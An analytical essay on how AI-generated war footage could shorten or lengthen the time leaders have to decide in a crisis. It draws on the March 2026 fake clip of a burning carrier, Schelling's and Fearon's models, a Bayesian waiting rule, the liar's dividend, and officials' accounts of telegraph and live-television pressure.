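# AI-Generated Conflict Footage and the Time Leaders Have to Decide in a Crisis

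## How news enters a crisis decision

Synthetic footage is video, images or audio that someone has made or materially altered with AI and presents as a record of events. In wartime it circulates on the same platforms as genuine phone videos of attacks, and heads of government use those platforms too. Such footage could leave leaders less time to decide and push them toward force before they know what has happened. It may also make leaders who have seen many fakes hesitate over a real attack.

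A mild version of the problem arose in March 2026, while the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. President Donald Trump saw a video of the American aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln on fire and called a general to ask whether the ship was burning. "It looks like it's burning down," Trump recalled saying, according to the White House's *Remarks During a Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026). The general said it was not.

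That check took one telephone call. Suppose instead that the ship had not answered its radio for three hours, while half the country had seen the clip and senators were on television asking what the president meant to do. Or suppose that the next clip is genuine, and a president who remembers the Lincoln incident ignores it. To tell whether synthetic footage hurries leaders, slows them down or mostly makes no difference, we need to be fairly exact about what a leader is short of in a crisis.

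### Crisis and decision time

A crisis is a situation in which leaders see a serious threat, a high chance of violence and limited time to respond. This closely follows the definition of a foreign policy crisis in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2007), a standard dataset of international crises. The dataset specifies that the leaders are a state's highest-level decision-makers, the threat is to basic values and the violence is military hostilities.

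Whether a situation is a crisis depends on what leaders perceive. Hermann (1969) explained why in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*: decision-makers act on their own interpretation of a situation, even if it is wrong. An attack that never happened can therefore start a crisis if leaders believe in it for long enough. The shortage of time is also partly a matter of perception. Hermann and Dayton (2014) compared 81 cases in *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers* and found that perceived urgency and surprise helped shape how policymakers made decisions. Their cases were threats that cross borders, a broader category than military confrontations, so the finding applies to war only by extension.

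Decision time is the time between learning of an event and having to choose a response or, by not choosing, let the default stand. In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy had six days between learning of the Soviet missiles in Cuba and announcing them to the public. In *Retweets to Midnight*, Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas (2020) imagine the same crisis with commercial satellites and social media. Private analysts might have published pictures of the missile sites on 12 October, four days before Kennedy himself knew, and he would have had to deliberate in front of an alarmed public. The thought experiment proves nothing about how Kennedy would have behaved, but it illustrates how secrecy gave him much of his time.

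Leaders in a crisis can face both physical and political deadlines. If a government plans to launch its land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them, the warheads' flight time sets a physical deadline that no news report or video can change. Political deadlines include the evening news, the opening of the stock exchange and a press conference where reporters will ask about the burning ship. Footage almost entirely affects political deadlines, which leaders can miss if they accept the consequences.

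Compression means that leaders have either less time to decide or more checking to do in the time they have. Escalation is a step that intensifies or widens a conflict, and it need not involve firing a weapon. Jablanski and colleagues cite the political scientist Kelly Greenhill, who counts harsher rhetoric, larger war aims and looser rules about when soldiers may shoot as political escalation. A president can issue a harsher statement from a phone in under a minute, long before anyone has finished a check, and may then find it hard to back down.

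### Four tasks and a timetable

Four tasks have to fit into decision time. Somebody in the government must notice the report and get it to the leader. Staff must check whether the event happened and, if it did, who was responsible. The leader and advisers must deliberate over what to do. Then they must give orders to their own forces and communicate the choice to the public, allies and the adversary.

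When time runs short, governments usually shorten deliberation, because the other three tasks each take a minimum amount of time. The timetable below illustrates this with invented figures for a government that hears that a missile has struck one of its ships.

| Situation | Notice | Check | Deliberate | Communicate | Choice due after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No footage in public | 0:30 | 3:00 | 7:30 | 1:00 | 12:00 |
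| Footage brings the public deadline forward | 0:30 | 3:00 | 1:30 | 1:00 | 6:00 |
| Doubtful footage lengthens the check | 0:30 | 7:00 | 3:30 | 1:00 | 12:00 |
| Earlier deadline and longer check together | 0:30 | 7:00 | none (2:30 short) | 1:00 | 6:00 |
| Genuine footage shortens the check | 0:10 | 1:00 | 9:50 | 1:00 | 12:00 |

News can shorten the time for a decision in two ways. It can make the public expect an answer sooner, which live television could do long before AI. It can also make checking take longer, because staff now have to establish what a set of clips shows and whether any of them is real. Synthetic footage mainly has this second effect. When both happen together in the example, the government runs out of time before it can deliberate, and the leader has to choose on unconfirmed information or let the deadline pass. Letting it pass may well be better if the deadline was only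 political.

A genuine bystander video, the case in the last row, may reach a capital before the official report and settle in an hour what would otherwise have taken three, so distrusting all footage also loses time. The columns make the process look more orderly than it is, because staffs begin to weigh options while the check is still running. This overlap makes the differences in time smaller but doesn't reverse them.

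### How governments confirm an attack

Governments normally learn of attacks on their forces from military and intelligence sources rather than social media. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radar tracks the missile in flight. Intercepted radio traffic may reveal whether the attacker's commanders think they hit anything. Imaging satellites can photograph the damage, but analysts may have to wait hours for one to pass overhead, and clouds block ordinary cameras. Units on the spot are often the quickest source. Analysts look for agreement among sources that could not have copied one another. A clip from the internet is one more source of this kind, but a weak one until somebody has established where and when it was filmed.

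The state that has supposedly been attacked tends to know more than anyone except the attacker, because it can call its own ship. On 1 March 2026, as a clip circulated with the claim that four ballistic missiles had struck the Lincoln, US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, announced that the missiles had not come close. *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire* (Duke, 2026) quoted that statement as evidence against the clip. Outsiders had to rely on the footage and common sense. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026) describes how fact-checkers compared the lines on the ship in one video with photographs of the real carrier, and adds that people near a real sinking would have seen it and might have filmed it.

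This advantage has limits. An attack may knock out the communications by which headquarters would have learned of it. A government can know that a ship is on fire without knowing who set the fire or whether it was deliberate. If a video shows a government's soldiers committing a massacre, the government may have to investigate its own units, whose members have reasons to keep quiet. It is also hard for a government to convince others of what it knows. Governments at war are known to hide their losses, so fewer people believe a truthful denial than should.

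### Five routes from footage to decision

Footage can affect a leader's decision even if the leader doesn't believe it is real. It can do so in five ways, which differ in who has to believe it.

The leader may see the footage directly. Official information normally reaches a president through analysts who say how sure they are, but a clip on a phone comes without that assessment. Jablanski and colleagues expect leaders' personal information to include raw social media feeds beside the vetted reports, and they think this will make impulsive leaders more likely to act on impulse. Trump's call to the general came about this way, and in that case quickly reaching one informed person was a remedy that worked.

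The public may believe a false clip and demand action even when the leader knows it is false. Jablanski and colleagues, citing research on China, report that publics strongly disapprove of inaction after a provocation. If that holds more widely, a leader whose general correctly identifies a clip as fake must still convince the public that it is.

The adversary may read the footage as a signal. Governments monitor what the other side's leaders and officers post, partly to work out what they intend. A fabricated video of missile launchers leaving their barracks, or of a general announcing mobilisation, could therefore alarm a government that cannot inspect the barracks, while the government in the video does not know that it appears to be making a threat. Jablanski and colleagues describe a slower case, in which Russian official sources spread false stories about American missile defence sites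 in Poland and Romania, and Russia's own arms control negotiators came to believe them. The case shows that false claims can shape a government's view of its opponent, but it involved conventional propaganda and years of negotiation, so it does not show that this can happen within an hour.

Subordinates may pass the footage up the chain of command. If an embassy and a regional headquarters both report a port explosion based on the same clip, an official two levels higher sees two reports with a single source. A commander with authority to act without asking may also respond before the reports reach the capital. But Jablanski and colleagues cite a warning that a long run of manipulated false alarms could dull people's reactions and lead officials to countermand a real warning.

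Markets or allies may react to footage before it is confirmed. Traders who wait for confirmation may lose money to those who sell at once, and an allied government has its own frightened public. The leader then has to respond to a fall in share prices or an urgent call from an ally, even if the footage behind it is false. Jablanski and colleagues also expect adversaries to use false material to make NATO members, South Korea or Japan doubt American promises to defend them.

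AI-mediated news, which reaches people through a chatbot's answer, an automatic summary or an AI fact-check, can feed any of these routes. Tuquero notes that during the Iran war, people asked chatbots whether what they were seeing was true. Each answer adds a step between the event and the person who has to judge it.

Plenty of misleading war footage is not AI-generated. Tuquero found footage of a 2015 warehouse explosion in Tianjin, China, presented as a scene from the Iran war, and Duke thought the burning-carrier clip probably came from a video game. Old and mislabelled clips travel by the same five routes as AI-generated ones, but AI changes the supply of misleading footage.

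### What video tools can do at the end of 2026

Current tools produce video with matching sound, usually in clips of 15 to 30 seconds. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) places at least one open-weights model among the three best for quality. Anyone can download and run an open-weights model, so no company can refuse a user's request. As recently as March, Tuquero suggested that a length of eight seconds or less might be a sign of AI, but that hint is less useful now that clips are usually longer.

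Viewers often fail to recognise video made by the better AI tools. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had nine generators continue the opening frames of genuine videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from open models as generated, but only 52.9% of those from closed commercial models. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) found similar results for videos of people speaking to camera, with participants spotting 52.6% of the fakes and recognising 76% of the real videos. Those clips were silent and five seconds long, so viewers lacked the sound, captions and news context they would have in a crisis.

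Such clips cost very little to make. Google charges $0.07 per second for its Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash model, 30% less than for the previous version, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026), so a 15-second clip costs about a dollar. With the fastest open model they used, Shykula and colleagues needed about three minutes per clip on a single high-end graphics processor, or about 480 clips a day.

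A larger number of fakes does damage even if they never become more realistic. Suppose ten real clips of an attack and ten fakes are in circulation. If the rates that Shykula and colleagues measured hold for footage of attacks too, viewers will accept about eight of the real clips and five of the fakes, so roughly six in ten of the clips they accept will be genuine. Raising the number of fakes to ninety would cost perhaps a hundred dollars. Viewers would judge each clip as accurately as before, but fewer than one in six of the clips they accepted would be genuine. An intelligence service has better methods than these viewers had, but its analysts still have to spend time on every clip that it cannot safely ignore.

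## Theory: why footage could hasten a decision or delay it

A leader who receives an alarming clip can act on it, dismiss it, or wait while staff check it. Most of the relevant theory predicts haste, and much of it is older than deepfakes. The argument for delay starts from the premise that a clip is weak evidence of an attack if it could easily exist without one.

### Fear of a first strike

The economist Schelling (1980) gave the classic account of what he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same. Two armed states could fight a war that neither wanted for the same reason, if striking first gives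 an advantage.

Schelling then asked whether such fears build on each other. In his basic model, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and falling victim to a surprise attack at −0.5. Each side also has a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or accident. If each chance is 20%, peace remains the better choice for both, and mutual fear adds nothing to the danger. If either chance exceeds 50%, the other side does better to attack first, and because both sides can work this out, both attack. The danger from mutual fear therefore jumps at a threshold instead of growing gradually.

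A false clip could raise a government's estimate of the chance that its rival will attack. In the model, a rise from 20% to 40% changes nothing, but a rise from 45% to 55% leads to war, so a clip that would do no harm in a quiet year might start a war in a tense one. The model also assumes that each side knows what the other fears. A forged video of missile launchers breaks that assumption if the government it supposedly shows has never seen it. Schelling thought that two sides could agree not to shoot if they could talk and check each other's understanding.

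Fears build on each other when people shoot from nervousness. When a householder confronts a burglar, each one's twitch frightens the other. Schelling showed that even a perfectly calm government can get into the same spiral if its warning system makes mistakes. The system may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or a plane for a seagull, and on a given budget a government can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A government that becomes more afraid will sensibly demand less evidence before it launches. This makes a mistaken launch more likely, which gives the other side a reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

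Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose each side has a 1% chance of attacking by mistake, plus half the chance it sees of the other side attacking. Both settle at 2%. If a fake clip adds one percentage point to the first side's chance, that side settles at 3.3%, and the second side, which never saw the clip, rises to 2.7%. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both start at 10% and the same clip raises them to about 15%. A forgery is therefore more dangerous when two governments watch each other closely. Staff who have already lowered their standard of evidence are also easier to fool with the next clip.

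### Public threats

A leader who has promised retaliation may find it hard to back down, even after learning that the clip was fake. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which is the political damage at home from retreating from a public threat or promise. This cost rises as the public confrontation continues.

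Footage can create an audience cost only indirectly, by prompting a leader to make a threat. Suppose a president watches a clip of a burning ship and promises to punish the country responsible. If the audience cost of retreat rises from zero by 2 points an hour, and the president would lose 10 points by using force, retreat becomes the worse choice after five hours. If the staff need seven hours to establish that the clip is fake, their answer comes two hours after that point.

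A promise to avenge a burning ship lapses if no ship burned, but this frees the leader only if the public accepts the correction. Leaders can also avoid committing themselves by keeping their threats vague, and many probably do. Audience costs are hard to observe for a related reason. If the costs are large, leaders foresee them and never back down, so nobody sees them incurred (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco 2018, *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*).

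Fearon also thought that audience costs help each side learn whether the other would rather fight than settle, because a leader who doesn't mean a threat has reason to avoid making it in public. He suggested that democracies can therefore signal their intentions more credibly, which might ease mistrust between them. Forged footage undermines this benefit. The adversary sees a public threat and infers settled resolve, when the president is only reacting to a video, and the adversary may not know which video prompted the threat.

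### Judgment under pressure

Both of these arguments apply to leaders who calculate. *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2020), a Hoover Institution book, is more concerned with leaders who act without calculating. It argues that social media add to information overload and encourage "fast thinking", with potentially catastrophic results for nuclear powers.

The phrase comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguished quick, emotional judgment from slow, effortful reasoning. The political psychologist McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, stresses that people rely heavily on quick judgment because it works well most of the time. It goes wrong on problems that call for statistics, and time pressure makes people more likely to use it on them. Whether a piece of footage is genuine is partly a statistical problem, as the Bayes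 example below shows. The footage also shows people dying, and leaders usually have to judge it under a deadline.

Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr (2020) point out in *Crisis Stability and the Impact of the Information Ecosystem* that both Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev reacted aggressively at first in October 1962 and came to prefer more cautious options. The White House persuaded the New York Times and the Washington Post to hold the story until Kennedy had spoken. Jablanski and colleagues imagine anonymous accounts, run by disgruntled Pentagon officials, leaking the plan to invade Cuba. Under pressure from the public and his generals, Kennedy might then have lost the freedom to choose which of Khrushchev's letters to answer, a choice that helped end the crisis. The leaders' later reactions were better than their first ones in this crisis, though one case can't establish that time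 makes leaders wiser.

More information can also prevent a crisis. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr think that a secret deployment like the Soviet one in Cuba is less likely today, because satellites would reveal it earlier. They add that getting more information sooner doesn't mean that governments interpret it correctly.

McDermott and Fearon disagree, in effect, about which leaders a false clip endangers most. McDermott worries about personalist rulers, whose power rests on themselves more than on institutions. They don't need to persuade a wider coalition, and their advisers, chosen for loyalty, are unlikely to tell them that a video that has upset them is fake. In Fearon's model, democratic leaders are more at risk because they find it harder to back down in front of their voters. Both could be right, in which case a forger would target the leader directly in a personalist regime and the public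 in a democracy.

### Forged provocations

A third party that wants two states to fight, or wants their reconciliation to fail, can fabricate an insult or an attack and leave the two governments to respond to each other. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, cite the crisis between Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which a hacker may have inflamed by planting false quotations from Qatar's emir on a Qatari news site. They add that the hacker could then have "leaked" a convincing fake recording of the emir, supposedly from an intelligence agency, to back up the quotations.

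AI lets more people try this. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) observes that nearly any actor in a conflict can now produce realistic audio, video and text of an opponent's political and military leaders. Herbert Lin, who co-wrote *Retweets to Midnight*, makes a similar point about language models in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*. He writes that their users need much less expertise, so there are more possible culprits. Having more suspects slows attribution, and a government in a hurry may blame its usual enemy.

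A skilled forger would also choose when to release a clip. One who wanted to wreck a peace summit, for example, would release it while the delegations were meeting. Chesney and Citron use the term "decisional chokepoint" for a narrow window in which people make an irrevocable decision and false information can do irreparable harm. Their example of bad timing is the Russian operation against Emmanuel Macron in the French election of 2017. The Russians stole documents from his campaign, altered some and released a large number, but left enough time for the campaign and journalists to find the flaws.

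Such a provocation could turn a small war into a large one. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, express the chance of this as a product of four factors: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join them on opposite sides, how often their involvement escalates, and how often de-escalation fails. They argue that direct communication and hours in which to decide helped the superpowers control such conflicts during the Cold War. They expect AI to shorten the time for decisions and synthetic media to weaken the shared facts on which crisis communication depends. Forged footage would thus affect both of the last two factors. They judge the direction of these effects but don't estimate their size.

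A third party that forges footage to set two governments against each other still has a difficult job. The governments can call each other, and each knows a great deal about what its own forces did. The forger also needs targets that already expect the worst of each other, because friendly states would probably clear up a fake insult by phone.

### Deepfakes and nuclear warning

Several of these arguments apply together to nuclear weapons. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, December 2025), Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations explains that the United States and Russia are both prepared to launch on warning, which means firing their missiles once sensors detect an incoming attack and before it lands. This leaves a leader only minutes to decide. Under American law the president can order a launch without consulting anyone, and no one can recall an intercontinental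 missile after launch.

In those minutes, Dumbacher writes, officials try to confirm the warning with satellite data and other classified sources, but they may also check foreign leaders' recent statements, news reports and social media for context. Then they decide what to tell the president and how to present it. A deepfake can enter the process at this stage, or it can reach policymakers directly, and they may trust their own eyes and phones over an intelligence assessment. She imagines an American leader who, after watching a fake video, mistakes Russian missile tests for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an assault on an ally. Separately, she worries that AI software could misread sensor data and report an attack that isn't happening.

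A fake video can't make a missile appear on radar, so a president whose satellites and radars show nothing has strong grounds to disbelieve it. But in both of Dumbacher's examples, real missiles are in flight and the video supplies the wrong explanation. A fake is therefore more dangerous when it coincides with a real but harmless event, or with a false alarm like those warning systems have produced before.

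### Why common fakes should slow a leader down

The argument for delay uses Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(video | attack) / P(video | no attack)

The prior odds are the leader's estimate, before seeing the video, of the odds that an attack has happened. The posterior odds are the leader's estimate after seeing it. P(video | attack) is the chance that such a video would appear if the attack had happened. P(video | no attack) is the chance that it would appear anyway, whether as an AI fake, an old clip or a scene from a video game. All numbers below are illustrative.

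A leader might think there is a 10% chance that an attack has happened, which is odds of 1 to 9. A real attack would produce a video 90% of the time. If fakes are rare, and such a video would appear without an attack only 1% of the time, the video is 90 times as likely if the attack is real. The odds rise to 10 to 1, and the leader should be about 91% sure of an attack. If fakes are common, and such a video would appear without an attack 45% of the time, an identical video is only twice as likely if the attack is real. The odds rise to 2 to 9, and the leader should be about 18% sure.

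The same arithmetic applies to nuclear warning. If the prior odds of a nuclear attack are 1 to 100,000 and a sensor alarm is 1,000 times more likely during an attack than otherwise, the alarm alone raises the probability of an attack to about 1%. If a video then appears, a leader who assumes fakes are rare would put the probability at 47%, but if fakes are common, it is only 2%. Without the alarm, even a leader who trusted the video would put the probability below 0.1%.

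### When it pays to wait

A low probability doesn't settle what to do, because delay also has a price. Suppose the leader can retaliate now or check first. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, q the chance that checking exposes a fake in time, L the loss from wrongful retaliation and c the loss from delay if the attack is real. Retaliating now risks L whenever the attack is not real. Checking first costs c if the attack is real, and avoids L if it isn't and the check works. So the leader should wait if

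(1 − p) × q × L > p × c

Schelling had made much the same comparison in a footnote to his chapter, where he compared the odds that the other side would attack with the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly failing to attack. The waiting rule adds q because a check is worth the delay only if it can succeed.

With q = 0.8, L = 100 and c = 50, a leader who is less than about 62% sure does better to wait. The table applies this threshold to cases that all start from a 10% prior and differ only in how common fakes are.

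| Chance of such a video without an attack | Belief that the attack is real | Expected benefit of waiting | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 7 | 45 | Act |
| 5% | 67% | 27 | 33 | Act |
| 10% | 50% | 40 | 25 | Wait |
| 45% | 18% | 65 | 9 | Wait |

A leader should start to wait once the chance of such a video appearing without an attack passes roughly 6%, even though only about 38% of such videos would be false at that point.

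This assumes that the leader knows how common fakes are. The danger is greatest when fakes have become common and the leader still trusts video as if they were rare. Such a leader feels 91% sure of an attack and retaliates, although the attack is only 18% likely. The expected loss is 82, against 25 for waiting. A leader who makes the opposite mistake distrusts video when fakes are rare, and so waits when the attack is 91% likely. The expected loss is then 47, against 9 for retaliating. In this example, too much trust leads to a larger expected loss than too much doubt, but a greater loss from delay could reverse the order.

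The loss from delay, c, varies widely. Leaders may have minutes to decide under launch on warning and days or weeks in other situations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. If c were 500 in the example instead of 50, the rule would favour acting even on an 18% belief. But wrongful nuclear retaliation would also be vastly worse than a loss of 100, which raises the belief needed to act. Dumbacher's recommendation that accuracy take precedence over speed is mainly a claim about c. The United States loses less by waiting because it has forces that could strike back after a first attack. Current policy already allows the president to wait until a weapon has landed.

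Dumbacher also suggests that the government might require a period in which intelligence professionals validate the information behind a launch decision, which would raise q. A state that would lose all of its few missiles in a first strike has a much weaker case for waiting, whatever it thinks of the video.

### Where leaders depart from the model

The model describes how a leader should decide, but leaders may decide differently. McDermott notes that overconfident people tend to neglect the base rate, which is the prior probability in Bayes' rule. In the scenario where fakes are common, a leader who ignored the 10% prior and considered only how well the video fits an attack would be 67% sure that an attack had happened, when the correct figure is 18%. That error is enough to tip the choice toward retaliation. So a leader who knows that fakes are common can still act too soon by ignoring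 how likely an attack was before the video appeared.

Several fake clips may arrive together. If each clip is twice as likely to appear when the attack is real as when it is not, three independent clips would raise a leader's belief in the attack from 10% to 47%, and ten would raise it to 99%. But one forger may have made them all, and could make ten for the price of a meal. In that case they deserve hardly more weight than a single clip. A leader who has learned to doubt any one video may still find ten convincing, particularly if they show the same explosion from different streets. Analysts who look for independent sources therefore also have to check whether several clips share an author.

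A fake may also confirm what the leader already expects. A worried leader with a prior of 50% would be 67% sure of an attack after seeing the clip that should make a calm leader only 18% sure, and 67% is again past the point at which the rule favours acting. This isn't necessarily a bias, because a leader should need less evidence if an attack really was likely. Confirmation bias makes matters worse, since people look for support for what they already believe and discount the rest. A false clip is also most useful to a forger in periods of tension, so the chance of seeing one without an attack is higher just when the prior is high. If the chance of seeing such a video without an attack rose to 80% in a tense week, the worried leader should be only 53% sure, and should wait.

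A leader may also privately doubt a video that the public believes. Chesney and Citron thought this was the real use of a deepfake in international disputes. Capable intelligence agencies may well see through the fake, but an angry public can limit a government's options and perhaps force it to act. In the waiting rule, public anger adds a penalty for delay that falls on the leader whether or not the attack was real. Without that penalty, waiting is better by about 56 points when the leader puts the chance of a real attack at 18%. A leader who expects to lose more than that by appearing weak will do better personally by retaliating, even though waiting is still better for the country.

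Finally, real leaders have more than two options. They can put forces on alert while the check continues, which reduces the loss if the attack turns out to be real. But the adversary sees the alert and may become nervous, which brings back the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. It would be better to take a quiet measure, such as moving a few aircraft out of range, or to tell the adversary what the alert is for.

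### The liar's dividend

Common fakes also make it easier to deny real events by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Chesney and Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend", and a liar can gain it without forging anything. They point out that the dividend grows as the public comes to understand deepfakes, because people who have learned to doubt video will doubt genuine video too.

In a crisis, doubt about footage helps an attacker. A state that has shelled a town can call the footage fabricated, and a foreign government that is only 18% sure it is real will hold back. The attacked state is not deceived, since it can call the town's mayor. The denial works mainly on allies, mediators and parliaments, whose support the victim needs quickly. Experiments can test whether ordinary audiences accept such denials.

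A government that wants to avoid war might also dismiss genuine footage of damage from a limited strike as AI-generated, so that its own public stops demanding revenge. That could give diplomacy more time, at least until someone published satellite images of the damage. Doubt may slow the press too. Chesney and Citron expected news organisations to hesitate before reporting real and disturbing events, for fear that the evidence would turn out to be fake. Slower reporting gives leaders who have other sources more time to decide, but those who rely on the news get less warning.

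Someone who uses a forged video to provoke a war needs viewers to trust video, so he benefits when other forgeries are rare. Someone trying to hide an attack benefits when forgeries are common, because viewers then have more reason to doubt real footage. The provocateur can't keep forgeries rare, though, because they are cheap to make and forgers don't coordinate.

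## What officials said about live television

The fear that fast news forces leaders into rash decisions rests largely on statements by people who held office in the 1980s and 1990s, when television news became live and global. They said they had to respond to events before they understood them. Diplomats had already made a similar complaint about the telegraph.

### The telegraph and July 1914

The telegraph cut the time a message took between capitals from weeks or months to less than a day. Nickles (2003), in *Under the Wire*, argued that statesmen made more emotional decisions once disputes moved faster, and that the public was often belligerent in crises that developed quickly. Working diplomats also disliked the pace. Satow (1922), in *A Guide to Diplomatic Practice*, warned them that "Telegrams leave no time for reflection" and that it is hard to withdraw from a wrong course after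 announcing it.

Most of the crisis that led to the First World War went slowly. An assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914, but Austria-Hungary did not send Serbia an ultimatum until 23 July, and it declared war on 28 July. Even so, on 27 July the French ambassador to Russia, Maurice Paléologue, wrote in his diary that the number of telegrams and calls had overwhelmed him and that his head was spinning. Žukas (2026), in *Cousins on the Brink*, quotes the diary and cites Nickles for the view that the flood of messages made it harder for governments to reach decisions. But Steury (2004), in *Under the Wire*, a review of Nickles's book for the CIA's journal, concluded that speed "certainly was not the issue".

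Events moved quickly in the last days, but a fast channel helped only if people used it. On the morning of 28 July, Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum and decided that Austria no longer had grounds for war. His chancellor did not pass the full message on to Vienna, and Austria declared war the same day. Cost also discouraged people from using the telegraph. The American vice-consul general in Budapest, whose superiors wanted him to save money, sent his warnings of war by letter on 13 July. Steury notes that the letter reached Washington on 27 July, one day before the declaration.

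Gavin (2017), in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, doubts that anyone can usefully compare events, let alone technologies, more than a century apart. Still, the telegraph is a reason to be careful with what officials later said about live television, because the pace of July 1914 plainly distressed diplomats, but it is doubtful that the pace caused the war.

### The Berlin Wall comparison

Gilboa (2003), in *Television News and U.S. Foreign Policy*, compared how two American presidents responded to the Berlin Wall. In 1961 Kennedy waited eight days before making the first official American statement on its construction. In 1989 George H. W. Bush felt he had to comment less than eight hours after it fell. Gilboa concluded that the time for making policy had shrunk dramatically in under thirty years.

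Gilboa cites no source for either figure, and the two events called for different responses. In 1961 any statement would have told the Soviet Union something about whether the United States meant to resist. In 1989 the news was welcome, and Bush mainly had to decide how to talk about it. He kept his remarks subdued to avoid embarrassing the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and said he was not going to "dance on the wall". Television reporters who had expected him to celebrate a victory thought he looked listless. Bush responded as quickly as television required and drew some criticism for his manner, but he said what he would probably have said a week later.

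According to Gilboa, the historian Michael Beschloss warned in *Presidents, Television, and Foreign Crises* (1993) that fast coverage may push leaders to respond from intuition instead of careful deliberation, and asked whether Kennedy could have weighed his options in the Cuban missile crisis under the pressure of global television. The Kennedy example is hypothetical, so the argument needs support from people who had worked under that pressure.

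### Complaints from the White House and the State Department

James Baker, Bush's secretary of state, said that television pushes policymakers to take a position quickly. "You are in a real-time mode," he said. "You don't have time to reflect." *Clarifying the CNN Effect* (Livingston, 1997) quotes this remark and a similar one by Baker's press secretary, Margaret Tutwiler. Lawrence Eagleburger, who succeeded Baker, said that the public now heard of an event before the State Department had thought about it. Dee Dee Myers, President Bill Clinton's press secretary, guessed that in Kennedy's place Clinton would have had about 30 minutes before reporters on the White House lawn called him indecisive.

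While these officials complained about losing time to think, others said they had lost the time to find out what had happened. Madeleine Albright, secretary of state in Clinton's second term, said that officials respond to "a little nugget of fact" and then find that the context changes things. Marlin Fitzwater, Bush's press secretary, said that in most international crises "we virtually cut out the State Department and the desk officers", the department's specialists on particular countries. Their reports still mattered, he said, but arrived too late for the basic decisions. Richard Haass, who worked on Bush's National Security Council staff, could watch a speech live at two in the afternoon and then wait three hours or more for the CIA's account of it.

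Fitzwater's account suggests that governments short of time sometimes decide before they finish checking the facts, as well as deliberating less. That would matter more with synthetic footage than it did with CNN, because CNN's pictures usually showed real events.

### Livingston's three effects

The "CNN effect", named after the American channel that pioneered 24-hour news, is the claim that live global television news changes what governments do or how fast they do it. Livingston thought people used the term for several different things, and distinguished three of them.

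News can act as an accelerant, shortening the time for a response. It can also impede a policy that a government has already chosen, either by turning the public against it or by giving away military secrets. In October 1993, for example, Americans saw a crowd drag a dead American soldier through the streets of Mogadishu, and Clinton decided to withdraw from Somalia as soon as possible. During the Gulf War, an American network reported an artillery duel involving the 82nd Airborne Division, which could have revealed to Iraq that American forces were massing far to the west of Kuwait, but Iraqi intelligence missed the report.

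News coverage can also push a distant problem to the top of a government's agenda. Baker complained that television had declared the fighting in the Balkans a crisis but had not done the same for Rwanda. Livingston was sceptical of this effect, partly because most coverage of Somalia in 1992 followed official action.

Only the accelerant effect directly changes decision time, but all three effects can occur in the same crisis. Livingston also expected acceleration to depend on the kind of conflict. Where two sides deter each other, as in the Cold War or on the Korean peninsula, he thought news would have little effect while relations were stable but would speed up decisions once they became unstable. Schelling's model of mutual fear has a similar implication, since an alarm does far more damage when both sides are already nervous.

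Livingston also did not assume that acceleration is harmful. Haass told him that live television had also been an opportunity, because it let the administration reach Iraqis, allied publics and Americans at once. Nicholas Burns, a State Department spokesman, sometimes read carefully worded statements meant for governments that had no diplomatic relations with the United States, such as Iran and North Korea. Used this way, fast news gives a government more time by letting it communicate more quickly.

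### Gilboa's six constraints

Gilboa thought that the argument over whether television drives policy had drawn attention away from its less visible effects on policymakers, and described six ways live coverage constrains them. The most important here is the pressure to respond at once. Leaders who answer immediately may get it wrong, but asking for more time makes them look confused. As early as 1984, Lloyd Cutler, who had been President Jimmy Carter's counsel, said that if a president waits, the networks may report that his advisers are divided or that he cannot make up his mind. James Rubin, Albright's spokesman, wished that reporters would give officials a day or two to work out an answer instead of expecting one within hours.

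Most leaders get out of the dilemma by making a statement. According to Gilboa, a statement on television becomes a commitment to a policy, which leaders may find hard to reverse if they later decide it was a mistake. This resembles Fearon's audience cost, but it doesn't require a threat. A president who has told reporters that a missile hit a ship, and has said who fired it, will find it awkward to take back either claim if staff report that the ship had an engine fire.

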